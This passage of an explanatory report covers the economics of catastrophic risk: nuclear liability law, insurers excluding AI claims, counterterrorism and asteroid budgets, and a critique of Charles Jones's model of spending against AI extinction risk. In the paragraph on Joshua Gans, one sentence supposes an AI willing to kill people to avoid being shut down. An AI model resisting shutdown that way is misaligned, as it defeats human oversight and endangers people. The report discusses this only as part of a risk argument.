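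Others deny that there is a subsidy. Rothwell, quoted in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, later wrote that the industry had received no direct subsidy and that the Act protected the public better than ordinary liability would. Under ordinary liability, a company buys what insurance it can and goes bankrupt if the damage exceeds its assets. Heyes answered a similar argument by saying that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would receive a subsidy whether or not he crashed.

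Victims do have access to more money than a single bankrupt utility could pay, and owners do still avoid the cost of full cover. The legal limit's effect on safety depends on how much the owner would lose under ordinary liability. If bankruptcy would cap its loss at $5 billion anyway, a limit of $15.5 billion shared with the rest of the industry reduces its incentive to prevent an accident by only a few billion dollars, even if the accident would cost $100 billion.

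The subsidy also affects how many reactors companies build. Dick Cheney, then vice president, said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants without the Act. Heyes replied that this might be true but did not justify renewing the Act, because the government should not support an activity just because nobody would do it otherwise.

### Insurers and AI

Insurers began to withdraw from some AI risks in 2025. That November, TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* reported that three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, were asking regulators for permission to limit their exposure to claims over chatbots and AI agents. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, citing the Financial Times, reported that WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims resulting from any use of AI, and that AIG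 told Illinois regulators such claims would probably increase.

One of the insurers' main concerns was correlated losses, which strike many customers at once. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that a run of costly public failures had made them worry about such losses.

The withdrawal is incomplete. Most of the exclusions would rule out any claim related to AI, even indirectly, but *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that they are not yet standard and that companies can still avoid them fairly easily. The law firm Jones Day (2026) advises customers to check for new exclusions when renewing their policies and to negotiate narrower wording, such as wording that keeps cover for bodily injury and property damage.

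New policies are filling part of the gap. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes AI cover from Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's, and from the reinsurer Munich Re. This is a normal way for a market to adjust to a new hazard. A specialist insurer has more reason than a general one to learn which AI systems fail and to set its premiums accordingly.

These developments are only weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The exclusions mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and the claims that prompted them are far smaller than a catastrophe. Even without an exclusion, an ordinary corporate policy would pay only a tiny part of a $1 trillion loss. The exclusions still show that some insurers consider AI losses hard to price or spread at a scale of billions of dollars. American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but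 the Price-Anderson system covers those, and no comparable system covers the excluded AI losses.

### Proposals to restore the incentive

The most direct proposal is to require AI developers to carry insurance, as most American states require of drivers. A firm that must insure against all the harm it could cause pays the expected loss in premiums every year, even if its own assets are small, and it will drop projects that are not worth that cost.

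Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance leads firms to take more care if insurers can observe that care, and less if they cannot. His earlier paper gives the example of a utility with $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may cut back on training. Without insurance, cutting back would have put its own $200 million at risk. This concern predates AI. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would make people careless, and some Western countries also once prevented its sale.

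An insurer could check whether an AI laboratory restricts access to its systems or keeps records of dangerous behavior, but it would find it far more difficult to judge whether a new training method makes a system harder to control. Compulsory insurance is therefore likely to do more for routine security than for the research that might prevent the worst outcomes. Cover would also need a limit, since no insurer can offer $1 trillion, and the insurance would give laboratories no incentive to reduce losses above that limit.

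Another proposal is to use punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish or deter. Suppose a laboratory with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 billion accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Society's expected loss is $110 million a year, but the laboratory's is only $11 million because it could pay at most $10 billion after the disaster. If courts added $9 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the laboratory's expected loss would rise to $101 million.

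This works only if smaller accidents come from the same failures as the disaster and tend to happen first. Otherwise, a laboratory could prevent the accidents that courts punish without reducing the larger risk. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Zeckhauser doubted that courts set even ordinary damages correctly after a catastrophe, when the parties are angry and nobody represents the people who will pay for future precautions. If damages are too high, firms will spend too much on safety or leave the work to companies with little to lose.

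A third approach copies Price-Anderson, with private insurance, a shared industry pool and a government backstop. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear reactors. If five laboratories each promised $10 billion after an accident, the pool would provide $50 billion, or 5 percent of a $1 trillion loss. Each laboratory would bear a fifth of any payout from the pool, so it would have a strong reason to watch the others. The drawback is that, like an agreement to slow down, the arrangement could protect the laboratories' profits.

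### Whether anything else can do the job

Insurers can share large losses through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Both can solve the correlation problem at a moderate scale. The $1 billion loss in the earlier example would threaten one insurer, but a thousand investors could each risk $1 million of it and ask for a much lower return. But Zeckhauser cites research finding that tax and accounting rules make it harder to spread hurricane losses. The 1995 earthquake in Kobe caused about $30 billion in property damage, and he expected Japan to bear most of it because the country spread little of its risk abroad.

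Spreading risk among investors fails when the loss is large compared with the world economy. The disaster in the earlier example, which kills 100 million people, causes a loss of $1,000 trillion, roughly ten times the world's annual income. No combination of investors could pay that. Catastrophe bonds attract investors partly because a hurricane has little effect on the rest of their savings, but a disaster on this scale would ruin most of their other investments too.

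Governments can borrow and tax, so they can pay for larger losses than insurers can, but a government that promises to pay may remove the firm's reason to be careful. In an extreme case, the US government covers the entire accident liability of the Department of Energy's nuclear contractors, up to $16.6 billion. To keep contractors careful, the law instead sets fines for safety violations and allows criminal charges against employees and directors who knowingly and willfully break the rules. A nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee.

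Regulators can require precautions even when a firm could not pay for the harm it might cause and no insurer would cover it. But Shavell notes that regulators have to know which precautions to require, and that a firm that follows the rules still does not pay for the harm it may cause, so it may undertake projects that are not worth the risk.

Regulated firms also keep some freedom to cut corners. In the 1990s, plaintiffs including the City of Toronto challenged Canada's nuclear liability limit. Ralph Winter, an economist who testified in the case, relied on a memo that he thought showed that the utility Ontario Hydro weighed the cost of extra safety and looked for cheaper alternatives even under regulation. Heyes, who quotes the testimony, was skeptical of leaving nuclear safety to regulators. A well-run company should also look for cheaper ways to be safe, so the memo alone does not show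 that the utility was careless.

Regulators can also require too much spending. Zeckhauser cites estimates that two US agencies set asbestos standards that cost $144.8 million and $124.1 million per life saved, many times the value of a life implied by workers' wages. A risk is therefore not necessarily underfunded just because there is no insurance market for it. A firm will spend too little if nothing replaces the insurer, but a strict enough regulator can make it spend the right amount, or too much.

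## Catastrophic risks that did get money

Political and economic incentives do not always produce too little spending on catastrophic risks. The United States has spent heavily on nuclear safety and counterterrorism, and NASA's asteroid budget is now more than seventy times the figure Posner complained about. Covid-19 also led to enormous spending, though most of it paid for the response rather than preparation for the next pandemic. The marginal test still applies to each case.

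### Nuclear safety

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams, Pliskin and colleagues, 1995) is the best-known evidence that safety rules can cost too much. It compares published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to limits on toxic chemicals and radiation. The median was $42,000 for all the measures and $2.8 million for toxin control, the category that includes radiation. If a year of life is worth $100,000, the typical toxin control costs 28 times as much as the years of life it saves are worth.

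Puskin and Bunger (1996), of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), pointed out that some of the nuclear figures were wrong because Tengs and colleagues had copied errors from a secondary source. The errors greatly inflated the estimated cost of controlling radioactive emissions at two groups of nuclear facilities.

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling showed in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that many of the most expensive measures on the list were never implemented. Nine of the ten costliest were toxin controls that no agency ever put into force. The most expensive, at $99 billion per year of life saved, would have controlled chloroform from paper mills, and no agency had proposed it. Regulators often rejected such measures because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits, so the list partly consists of poor investments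 that the government avoided.

The same problem affects a famous claim from a follow-up study by Tengs and her supervisor John Graham, that moving money to better measures would save 60,200 more American lives a year. The EPA had put only 11 of the study's 90 environmental measures into force. But Tengs testified that the study treated only 20 of its 185 measures as having no effect, so it must have counted at least 59 rules that never existed as partly or fully in place. She replied that firms might have adopted some controls without a rule. Heinzerling doubted that firms would volunteer to pay tens of millions of dollars per year of life saved, and money that nobody was spending could not be moved to better measures.

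The disputed nuclear figures also concern radioactive emissions, a separate problem from meltdowns. The NRC weighs the cost of reducing radiation against a dollar value per person-rem, a unit that adds up the doses people receive. A report for the NRC gathered estimates of the value of life to help revise that figure. If each person-rem causes a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer and a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding one person-rem is worth $5,000. The NRC limits members of the public to a tenth of a rem a year, so sparing one person that entire dose would be worth $500.

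That price depends on how harmful low doses are, which is still in dispute. *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026), a response by the advocacy group Committee to Bridge the Gap to a radiation rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, argues that research over the past few decades has shown low doses to be more harmful than scientists thought. If the group is right, the price should rise, and some rules that look wasteful would be worth their cost.

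Defenders of strict reactor rules can point to the accident record. According to Bodanski (2004), only two reactor accidents had caused clearly identifiable deaths by 2004. An explosion at Idaho Falls killed three workers, and Chernobyl killed 31 operators and firefighters within about two months, not counting later cancers. The low death toll could mean that the rules worked, or that the danger was always small and the rules were excessive.

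Rules that worked well overall can still include some that cost too much. Suppose a reactor accident would cause $90 billion in damage, about the public damage from Fukushima. One set of rules costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of the accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which prevents $81 million of expected loss a year. A second set costs another $10 million a year and cuts the chance to 1 in 20,000, which prevents only another $4.5 million. Together the two sets prevent more than four times what they cost, but the reactor owner would be right to complain about the second, which costs more than it prevents.

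Protective measures can also kill people directly. Callen and Mckenna report in *Saving Lives and Preventing Injuries from Unjustified Protective Actions* that about 50 patients died during or shortly after an evacuation in the response to Fukushima. They warn that exaggerated fear of radiation can lead officials to take precautions that do more harm than good.

The case that too much is spent is therefore fairly good for some controls on routine radiation and much weaker for accident prevention. Either way, nuclear safety does not look neglected in the way Posner described. One reason may be that plant owners and their customers pay most of the cost, so politicians can demand more safeguards without having to find the money in a budget.

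### Counterterrorism after 2001

*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart 2014) estimates that the United States spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism before the September 11, 2001 attacks and about $75 billion a year more a decade later, in 2010 dollars. This increase consists of $50 billion for federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for states and cities. The increase excludes private-sector costs and the time travelers lose in security lines.

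Their method resembles Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis, but adds the estimate Parson wanted of how much the spending reduces the risk. They assume that the older measures and a more watchful public would prevent 45 percent of the losses from terrorism, and that the extra $75 billion prevents another 50 percent. They think the second figure is generous, because the cheapest effective measures usually come first. They then calculate how many attacks there would have to be each year in the absence of any counterterrorism measures for the extra money to break even.

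| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed for $75 billion a year to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 4 a day |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| September 11 attacks | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

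The actual record is far below most of these numbers. In the 12 years after the 2001 attacks, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, and they killed 19 people. A Cato Institute post on counterterrorism spending considered values of up to $15 million per life saved. At that value, if saving lives were the only benefit, the extra money would have to save 5,000 lives a year to be justified.

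The low death toll could mean that the security worked. Mueller and Stewart accept that more plots would have succeeded without it, but think few could have caused even $500 million in damage. Many plotters had plans far beyond their abilities, and some only meant to set off a grenade in a trash bin or shoot at a recruiting office. Officials may have kept bigger plots secret, but a Washington Post reporter who asked agencies for examples, even in general terms, received none. The FBI estimated that only one terrorism case in four led to terrorism charges, but none of those who served short sentences on lesser charges appear in the later cases. Security may also have deterred attacks on places such as military bases. Determined attackers could easily have chosen other targets, though, and there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before the new measures were working.

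Another reply is that terrorism does more harm than its death toll suggests, because it spreads fear. A study for the Department of Homeland Security recommended doubling the value of life for terrorism deaths. This makes little difference for the largest attacks. Lives account for about $20 billion of the $200 billion loss from September 11, so doubling their value raises the total by only a tenth. Mueller and Stewart also found that public fear varied a good deal between attacks. The Fort Hood shooting, which killed 13 people, caused little.

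Avoiding a war would be a much larger benefit. Security spending might have paid for itself if it had prevented an attack that led to wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, but Mueller and Stewart note that after 2001 the United States paid for both the security and the wars. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, an earlier article by Mueller and Stewart, lists among the harms of fear and security 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003 linked to fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening.

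Mueller and Stewart's estimate for the whole increase doesn't show the large differences between programs. The FBI's counterterrorism work costs about $3 billion a year. If it removed 90 percent of the risk, it would break even by preventing one attack like September 11 every 60 years. Hardened cockpit doors also appear to be worth their cost. Federal air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's work, and Mueller and Stewart think they add almost no protection.

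The total looks too large for the attacks that Americans have experienced, but the nuclear rows of the table show that this judgment depends heavily on the worst case. Mueller and Stewart consider a terrorist nuclear bomb very unlikely. Posner considers a bioterrorist attack that would cause a loss of $1 quadrillion. At that loss, the extra $75 billion a year would be worth spending if it halved an annual risk of only 1 in 6,700, which is within the range that Parson guessed. But scanners do not stop pathogens, and by Posner's figures only about $2 billion a year went to defense against such attacks. The United States could easily have spent too much on counterterrorism in general and too little on defense against the most destructive attacks.

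The lack of a check on spending may explain the pattern. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council called the Department of Homeland Security's methods for analyzing natural hazards "near state of the art" but found no adequate methods for terrorism. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook* (2022), the problem continued long afterward. The Cato Institute generally favors smaller government, and Mueller is a senior fellow there, so the handbook is not independent confirmation.

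### Asteroids

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across. In 2005 it extended the task to much smaller asteroids but provided hardly any money for the expanded search. According to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, the search received less than $4 million a year for the next five years, less than the travel budget of NASA's headquarters staff.

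| Fiscal year | NASA's planetary defense budget |
|---|---|
| 2009 | less than $4 million |
| 2014 (requested) | $40 million |
| 2022 | about $150 million |
| 2024 | $297 million |
| 2026 (requested) | $304 million |
| 2027 (planned in 2025) | $346 million |
| 2028 (planned in 2025) | $81 million |

Most of the recent money is for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for near-Earth objects. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304 million for planetary defense in 2026, of which $266 million is for the telescope. The rest of the planetary defense budget is about $40 million a year throughout the period. The planned fall in 2028 therefore reflects the end of the telescope's construction, the kind of one-time cost that a burst of political interest can fund.

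Even so, asteroid defense has been spared cuts proposed for other research. The same 2026 request would have cut NASA's planetary science budget by 32 percent from its 2024 level while slightly raising planetary defense. Congress rejected the wider cuts, but *Deja vu*, a Space.com article, reports that the administration again proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent for 2027. According to AGU (2026), the newsletter of a scientific society, a House committee's bill for that year would give NEO Surveyor $283.7 million to keep its launch on schedule. Dani Mendoza DellaGiustina, a geophysicist who leads a mission at the University of Arizona, told the Arizona Daily Star that the mission's uses for planetary defense had helped save it.

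The early surveys were cheap and productive. By 2006, as Parson reported, astronomers had cataloged 159 of an estimated 200 to 250 asteroids of at least a kilometer whose orbits pass within 7.5 million kilometers of Earth. Each asteroid found to be on a safe path lowers the estimated risk. In 2022, NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids by crashing its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos.

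Whether $300 million a year is now the right amount depends on the risk from objects not yet found. Parson put the expected toll from all impacts at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of it from the largest and rarest. Americans, at 4 percent of the total, would account for 40 to 400 of those deaths, worth $400 million to $4 billion at $10 million per life. To be worth its cost to Americans alone, a $300 million program would have to remove three-quarters of the risk at the low end, but less than a tenth at the high end. These figures predate most of the later searches, and the remaining risk is smaller. The old budget of $4 million was clearly too low, and the present one could be close to right.

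The same calculation suggests why the United States paid for asteroid detection that protects every country. Detection is a best-shot good, meaning the largest single effort determines how much protection everyone gets, and the United States could gain more than the whole cost. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* describes the 2022 budget as almost a rounding error in federal spending and says the program has long had support from both parties. But the United States also stood to gain in 2005, when it spent almost nothing. Free riding by other countries was not an obstacle then, so its absence cannot explain the later increase in spending.

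The timing suggests that the search for dangerous asteroids got money partly because it was useful to human spaceflight. The White House first proposed a fivefold increase in funding in 2010. In its 2014 request, NASA proposed doubling the search budget, partly to find a target for a planned mission that would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit.

The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 injured more than a thousand people and probably helped sustain funding, which had already begun to rise. NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). It had not been obvious which agency should be responsible. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart argued that the military should stay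 out of deflecting asteroids to avoid public panic, according to the space journalist Leonard David. Making one agency responsible may protect a budget once it exists. In early 2025, when the odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose above 1 percent, NASA's acting planetary defense officer told The Space Review that "everything that we've been preparing started happening." Later observations ruled out the impact.

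### Pandemics

According to Parson, Posner set natural pandemics aside in his 2004 book as too small to count as true catastrophes. A year later, in his Project Syndicate article, Posner listed them among the catastrophic risks and noted that the 1918–1919 influenza killed 20 to 40 million people. Natural pandemics do not come from technology, but many of the defenses against them, such as monitoring, protective equipment and rapid vaccine production, would also work against an engineered pathogen.

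US biodefense spending surged after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. Covid-19 was a far greater shock, and Congress approved trillions of dollars in relief. But it did not fund a September 2021 White House proposal to spend about $65 billion over seven to ten years preparing for future pandemics.

The proposal would have cost $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. If another pandemic cost the country $16 trillion, as Covid-19 may have, the proposal would break even by lowering the annual chance of one by 0.04 to 0.06 percentage points. For a pandemic that happens once a century, that would cut the chance by 4 to 6 percent. Nobody has measured what the proposal would have achieved, but vaccines that arrived a few months sooner could reduce the loss by a larger percentage.

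International funding has followed a similar course. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on pandemic preparedness, including $10.5 billion a year in international money that nobody had yet promised. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up that year to help fill the gap, raised about $2 billion in its early years, roughly a fifth of one year's gap. American policy has since moved further away from preparedness in at least one area, mRNA vaccines. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

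Of the four risks, pandemics have the strongest recent evidence of danger and probably the clearest case for more spending. Healy and Malhotra found the same preference for relief over preparedness in American spending on floods and storms.

### What the funded risks had in common

| Risk | Recent vivid event | Enemy or regulated industry | Cheap, measurable task | Agency in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
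| Nuclear accidents | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Regulated industry | Partly | The NRC |
| Terrorism | September 11 attacks, 2001 | Enemy | No | Department of Homeland Security, from 2002 |
| Asteroids | Chelyabinsk, 2013, after spending began to rise | Neither | Yes | A NASA office, from 2016 |
| Pandemics | Covid-19, from 2020 | Neither, if natural | No | Responsibility split among several agencies |

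A vivid event does not guarantee lasting money for prevention. Covid-19 killed far more Americans than all the other events together, yet it did not bring such funding. Having someone to act against seems to matter more. After September 11 the government could pursue terrorists, and after Three Mile Island it could impose rules on plant owners. There is no such target with a natural virus, and preparing for one requires taxpayers' money. Both cases with strong evidence of overspending involved a human opponent or an industry that could be made to pay, along with the dread that Slovic described.

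The search for dangerous asteroids got funding even though there was no enemy behind the threat. Congress could state the task in one sentence, with a percentage of asteroids to find and a list of discoveries that grew every year. A health department has no comparable way to show that it is 90 percent prepared for a pandemic. But a measurable task was not enough, since NASA spent under $4 million a year on the search for years while it had a clear target. Funding grew when the search also served NASA's other plans.

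These cases are enough to refute the claim that governments always underfund catastrophic risks. They cannot show which feature brings in money, because four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways and four cases cover at most four of them. Most of the evidence comes from one rich country, and the four cases are here because people paid attention to them, so risks that never attracted attention are missing. A fair test of whether governments systematically underfund these risks would start with a list drawn up without regard to budgets, unlike Posner's four hand-picked risks. It would then estimate what the next dollar would do for each risk and count how often spending fell short.

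## How much spending on AI risk a standard calculation supports

Nobody has estimates for AI as reliable as those for the likelihood of an asteroid impact or the cost of a telescope, but a cost-benefit calculation can still show which assumptions would justify a large budget. The Stanford economist Charles Jones made the most detailed attempt in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book. Under most of his assumptions, Americans should spend at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output, on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. Like Shulman and Thornley, he gets this result without counting future generations.

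### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing AI risk and consumes the rest, c. The model covers one period, which lasts ten years in the main case. At the end of it, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. A survivor has a future worth V, which the discount factor β reduces because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

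where u(c) is the well-being she gets from consumption. At the best x,

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is what she loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of her future. This first-order condition is the marginal test for underfunding, applied to one person. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

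x/c = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

Here η is the elasticity of risk, which Parson found missing from Posner's method, and δ is the risk itself. The last factor is the value of the rest of her life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones thinks the elasticity is plausibly at least 0.01, so that spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its current level. He sets the risk at 1 percent. Dividing a $10 million value of a statistical life by average American consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. The product is

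0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones reads this as a case for spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

The elasticity itself changes with spending, so his full calculation uses a formula like the one for the firm's safety spending earlier, except that some of the risk always remains:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx)

In the baseline, the risk without any spending (δ₀) is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it (φ). The effectiveness of spending, k, is set so that a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent (Jones's August 2025 slides). The value of life falls from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives and discounts the future by 1 percent a year.

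| Case | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
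| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last case includes as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of survival and nearly doubles the optimal level of spending.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. Average spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent.

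The best budget is zero when even the first dollar costs more than it buys. In Jones's model this happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years in the period, and W is the most people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60 percent of a year's GDP, and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below 1 if spending is five times less effective, or if the risk is only 0.1 percent. Spending nothing is therefore best if there is little risk or if money can do little about it.

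### Counting the cost of all ten years

The spending in Jones's baseline result would cost about four times as much as its benefits are worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes two-thirds of the removable risk. By Jones's own figures, removing all of that risk is worth 60 percent of a year's GDP, so removing two-thirds of it is worth 40 percent.

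The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending against income over the whole ten-year period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. A life worth 120 years of consumption is worth only 12 ten-year periods of consumption, so using 120 has the same effect as multiplying the value of a statistical life by ten, to $100 million. The mismatch is in the March 2025 version of the paper, and the August slides repeat the formula. In every case in the table, the spending costs more than the reduction in risk is worth.

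With the units matched, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing. The baseline product becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best budget is zero. The first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety in a more exact calculation. The best budget is above zero in about 15 percent of cases across Jones's ranges, compared with 67 percent in his simulations.

A large budget can still be justified after the correction, but the case for it depends much more on the size of the risk. If everything else stays at the baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

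The result of the rough calculation should also be read as a total for the whole period. An elasticity of 0.01, a 1 percent risk and a value of $10 million per life give $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for 340 million Americans. Over ten years, that is $34 billion a year. The rough formula supports some spending where the full model supports none because it assumes a constant elasticity, which makes the first few dollars extremely effective. No data show whether this assumption or the full model's is closer to the truth.

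Another estimate in Jones's published abstract does match the units. Someone who values her life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, and spreading that over two decades gives about 5 percent of GDP a year. But this is the most she would pay to remove the entire risk, so it would be a sensible budget only if the money removed most of it.

### Where the risk estimate comes from

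To support a risk of at least 1 percent, Jones cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. He reports that the median researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and that the averages were above 10 percent. His baseline is cautious by comparison.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York listed reasons to doubt such answers. People give distorted answers about small probabilities, tend to be overconfident, and are swayed by how a question is worded. He also quoted two critics of the survey. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected that people already worried about existential risk had funded, phrased and analyzed it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement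 of Artificial Intelligence, thought many of the questions took the same worried perspective.

These criticisms do not show that the researchers' estimates are too high. But the median doubled when the question changed, which suggests that many of them have no settled estimate, and building AI systems gives nobody practice at forecasting extinction. Individual experts also give very different estimates. Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, noted that some have given probabilities as low as the annual odds of a catastrophic asteroid impact, between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 700,000.

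How much spending the model supports depends on when the risk occurs as well as on its total size. Jones's model uses the probability of extinction within the period, but he reports the survey's medians without a date. Ord's estimate of a 10 percent AI risk over a century, which Shulman and Thornley used, comes to about 1 percent per decade if the risk is constant. That is below the 2.4 percent at which spending becomes worthwhile in the corrected baseline. If most of the risk falls in the next ten years, as people who expect very rapid progress believe, the same 10 percent would support a very large budget.

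### Covid-19 and asteroids as benchmarks

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. The country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their economic activity to avoid the virus. He suggests that if AI is at least as dangerous, giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce the risk could be worthwhile.

However, nobody chose the lost output as a safety budget by comparing costs with lives saved. It also fell mainly in one year, while Jones's model has people paying every year for a decade. Jones writes that there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two coauthors estimated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a death rate of 0.44 percent.

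Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepted that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk but pointed out that people who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves. A government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but a country that makes AI less likely to cause extinction protects everyone else as much as itself. What Americans will pay to save American lives may therefore be weak evidence of what they will pay to prevent extinction.

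She looked at asteroids for a closer comparison. She put American spending on planetary defense at a generous $3 billion over ten years and guessed that it had halved the risk of an impact that would kill much of the US population. She estimated that the risk before this work was 2.4 in a million a year. Halving it for ten years saves about 4,100 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million per life, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. If the protection lasts longer than ten years, the cost per life is even lower.

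Such a low figure has two possible explanations. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case Jones's benchmark is too high. Or they may value those lives normally while the government spends too little. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60 percent of Americans considered asteroid defense a top priority for NASA, which fits the second explanation better. Asteroids are an easier problem than AI, because engineers already know how to push one off course.

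### What the money would buy

Jones's estimate of effectiveness is the least supported number in his calculation. He cites no evidence that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, so his simulations cover almost every possibility from no effect to complete success. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a shortfall of more than a thousandfold), asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys and doubted that any was easy to buy.

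Lashkari questioned whether safety spending is separate from the pace of AI development. Jones treats AI progress as given and lets people spend money to make it safer, but most leading proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI is developed. Reducing the risk would then mean delayed medicines and lost income as well as spending on research. When Lashkari wrote, total US investment in AI was about 1 percent of GDP, about the same as Jones's minimum for safety spending.

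The economist Joshua Gans went further in *I think we will be ok*, written after the conference where Jones presented the paper. He argued that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow progress dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. He found that value reassuring, because an AI that would kill people only to avoid being shut down has little reason to do so while they depend on it. This argument covers only one route to disaster. Gans expects people to misuse AI before any such system exists, and safeguards against misuse do not obviously require slower progress.

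In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, easy to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per American, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. At his baseline effectiveness it would lower the risk by about 0.01 points, but a program three times as effective is not hard to imagine. In January 2026, according to Gilson (2026), he told Stanford's business school that the right amount was at least 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now." He described AI laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone would change little, and suggested that a tax on the chips used for AI could fund safety research.

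Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh chose Jones to co-lead a group that will assess how AI and other technologies affect productivity and jobs, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's announcement, *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*.

### Paying in computing power

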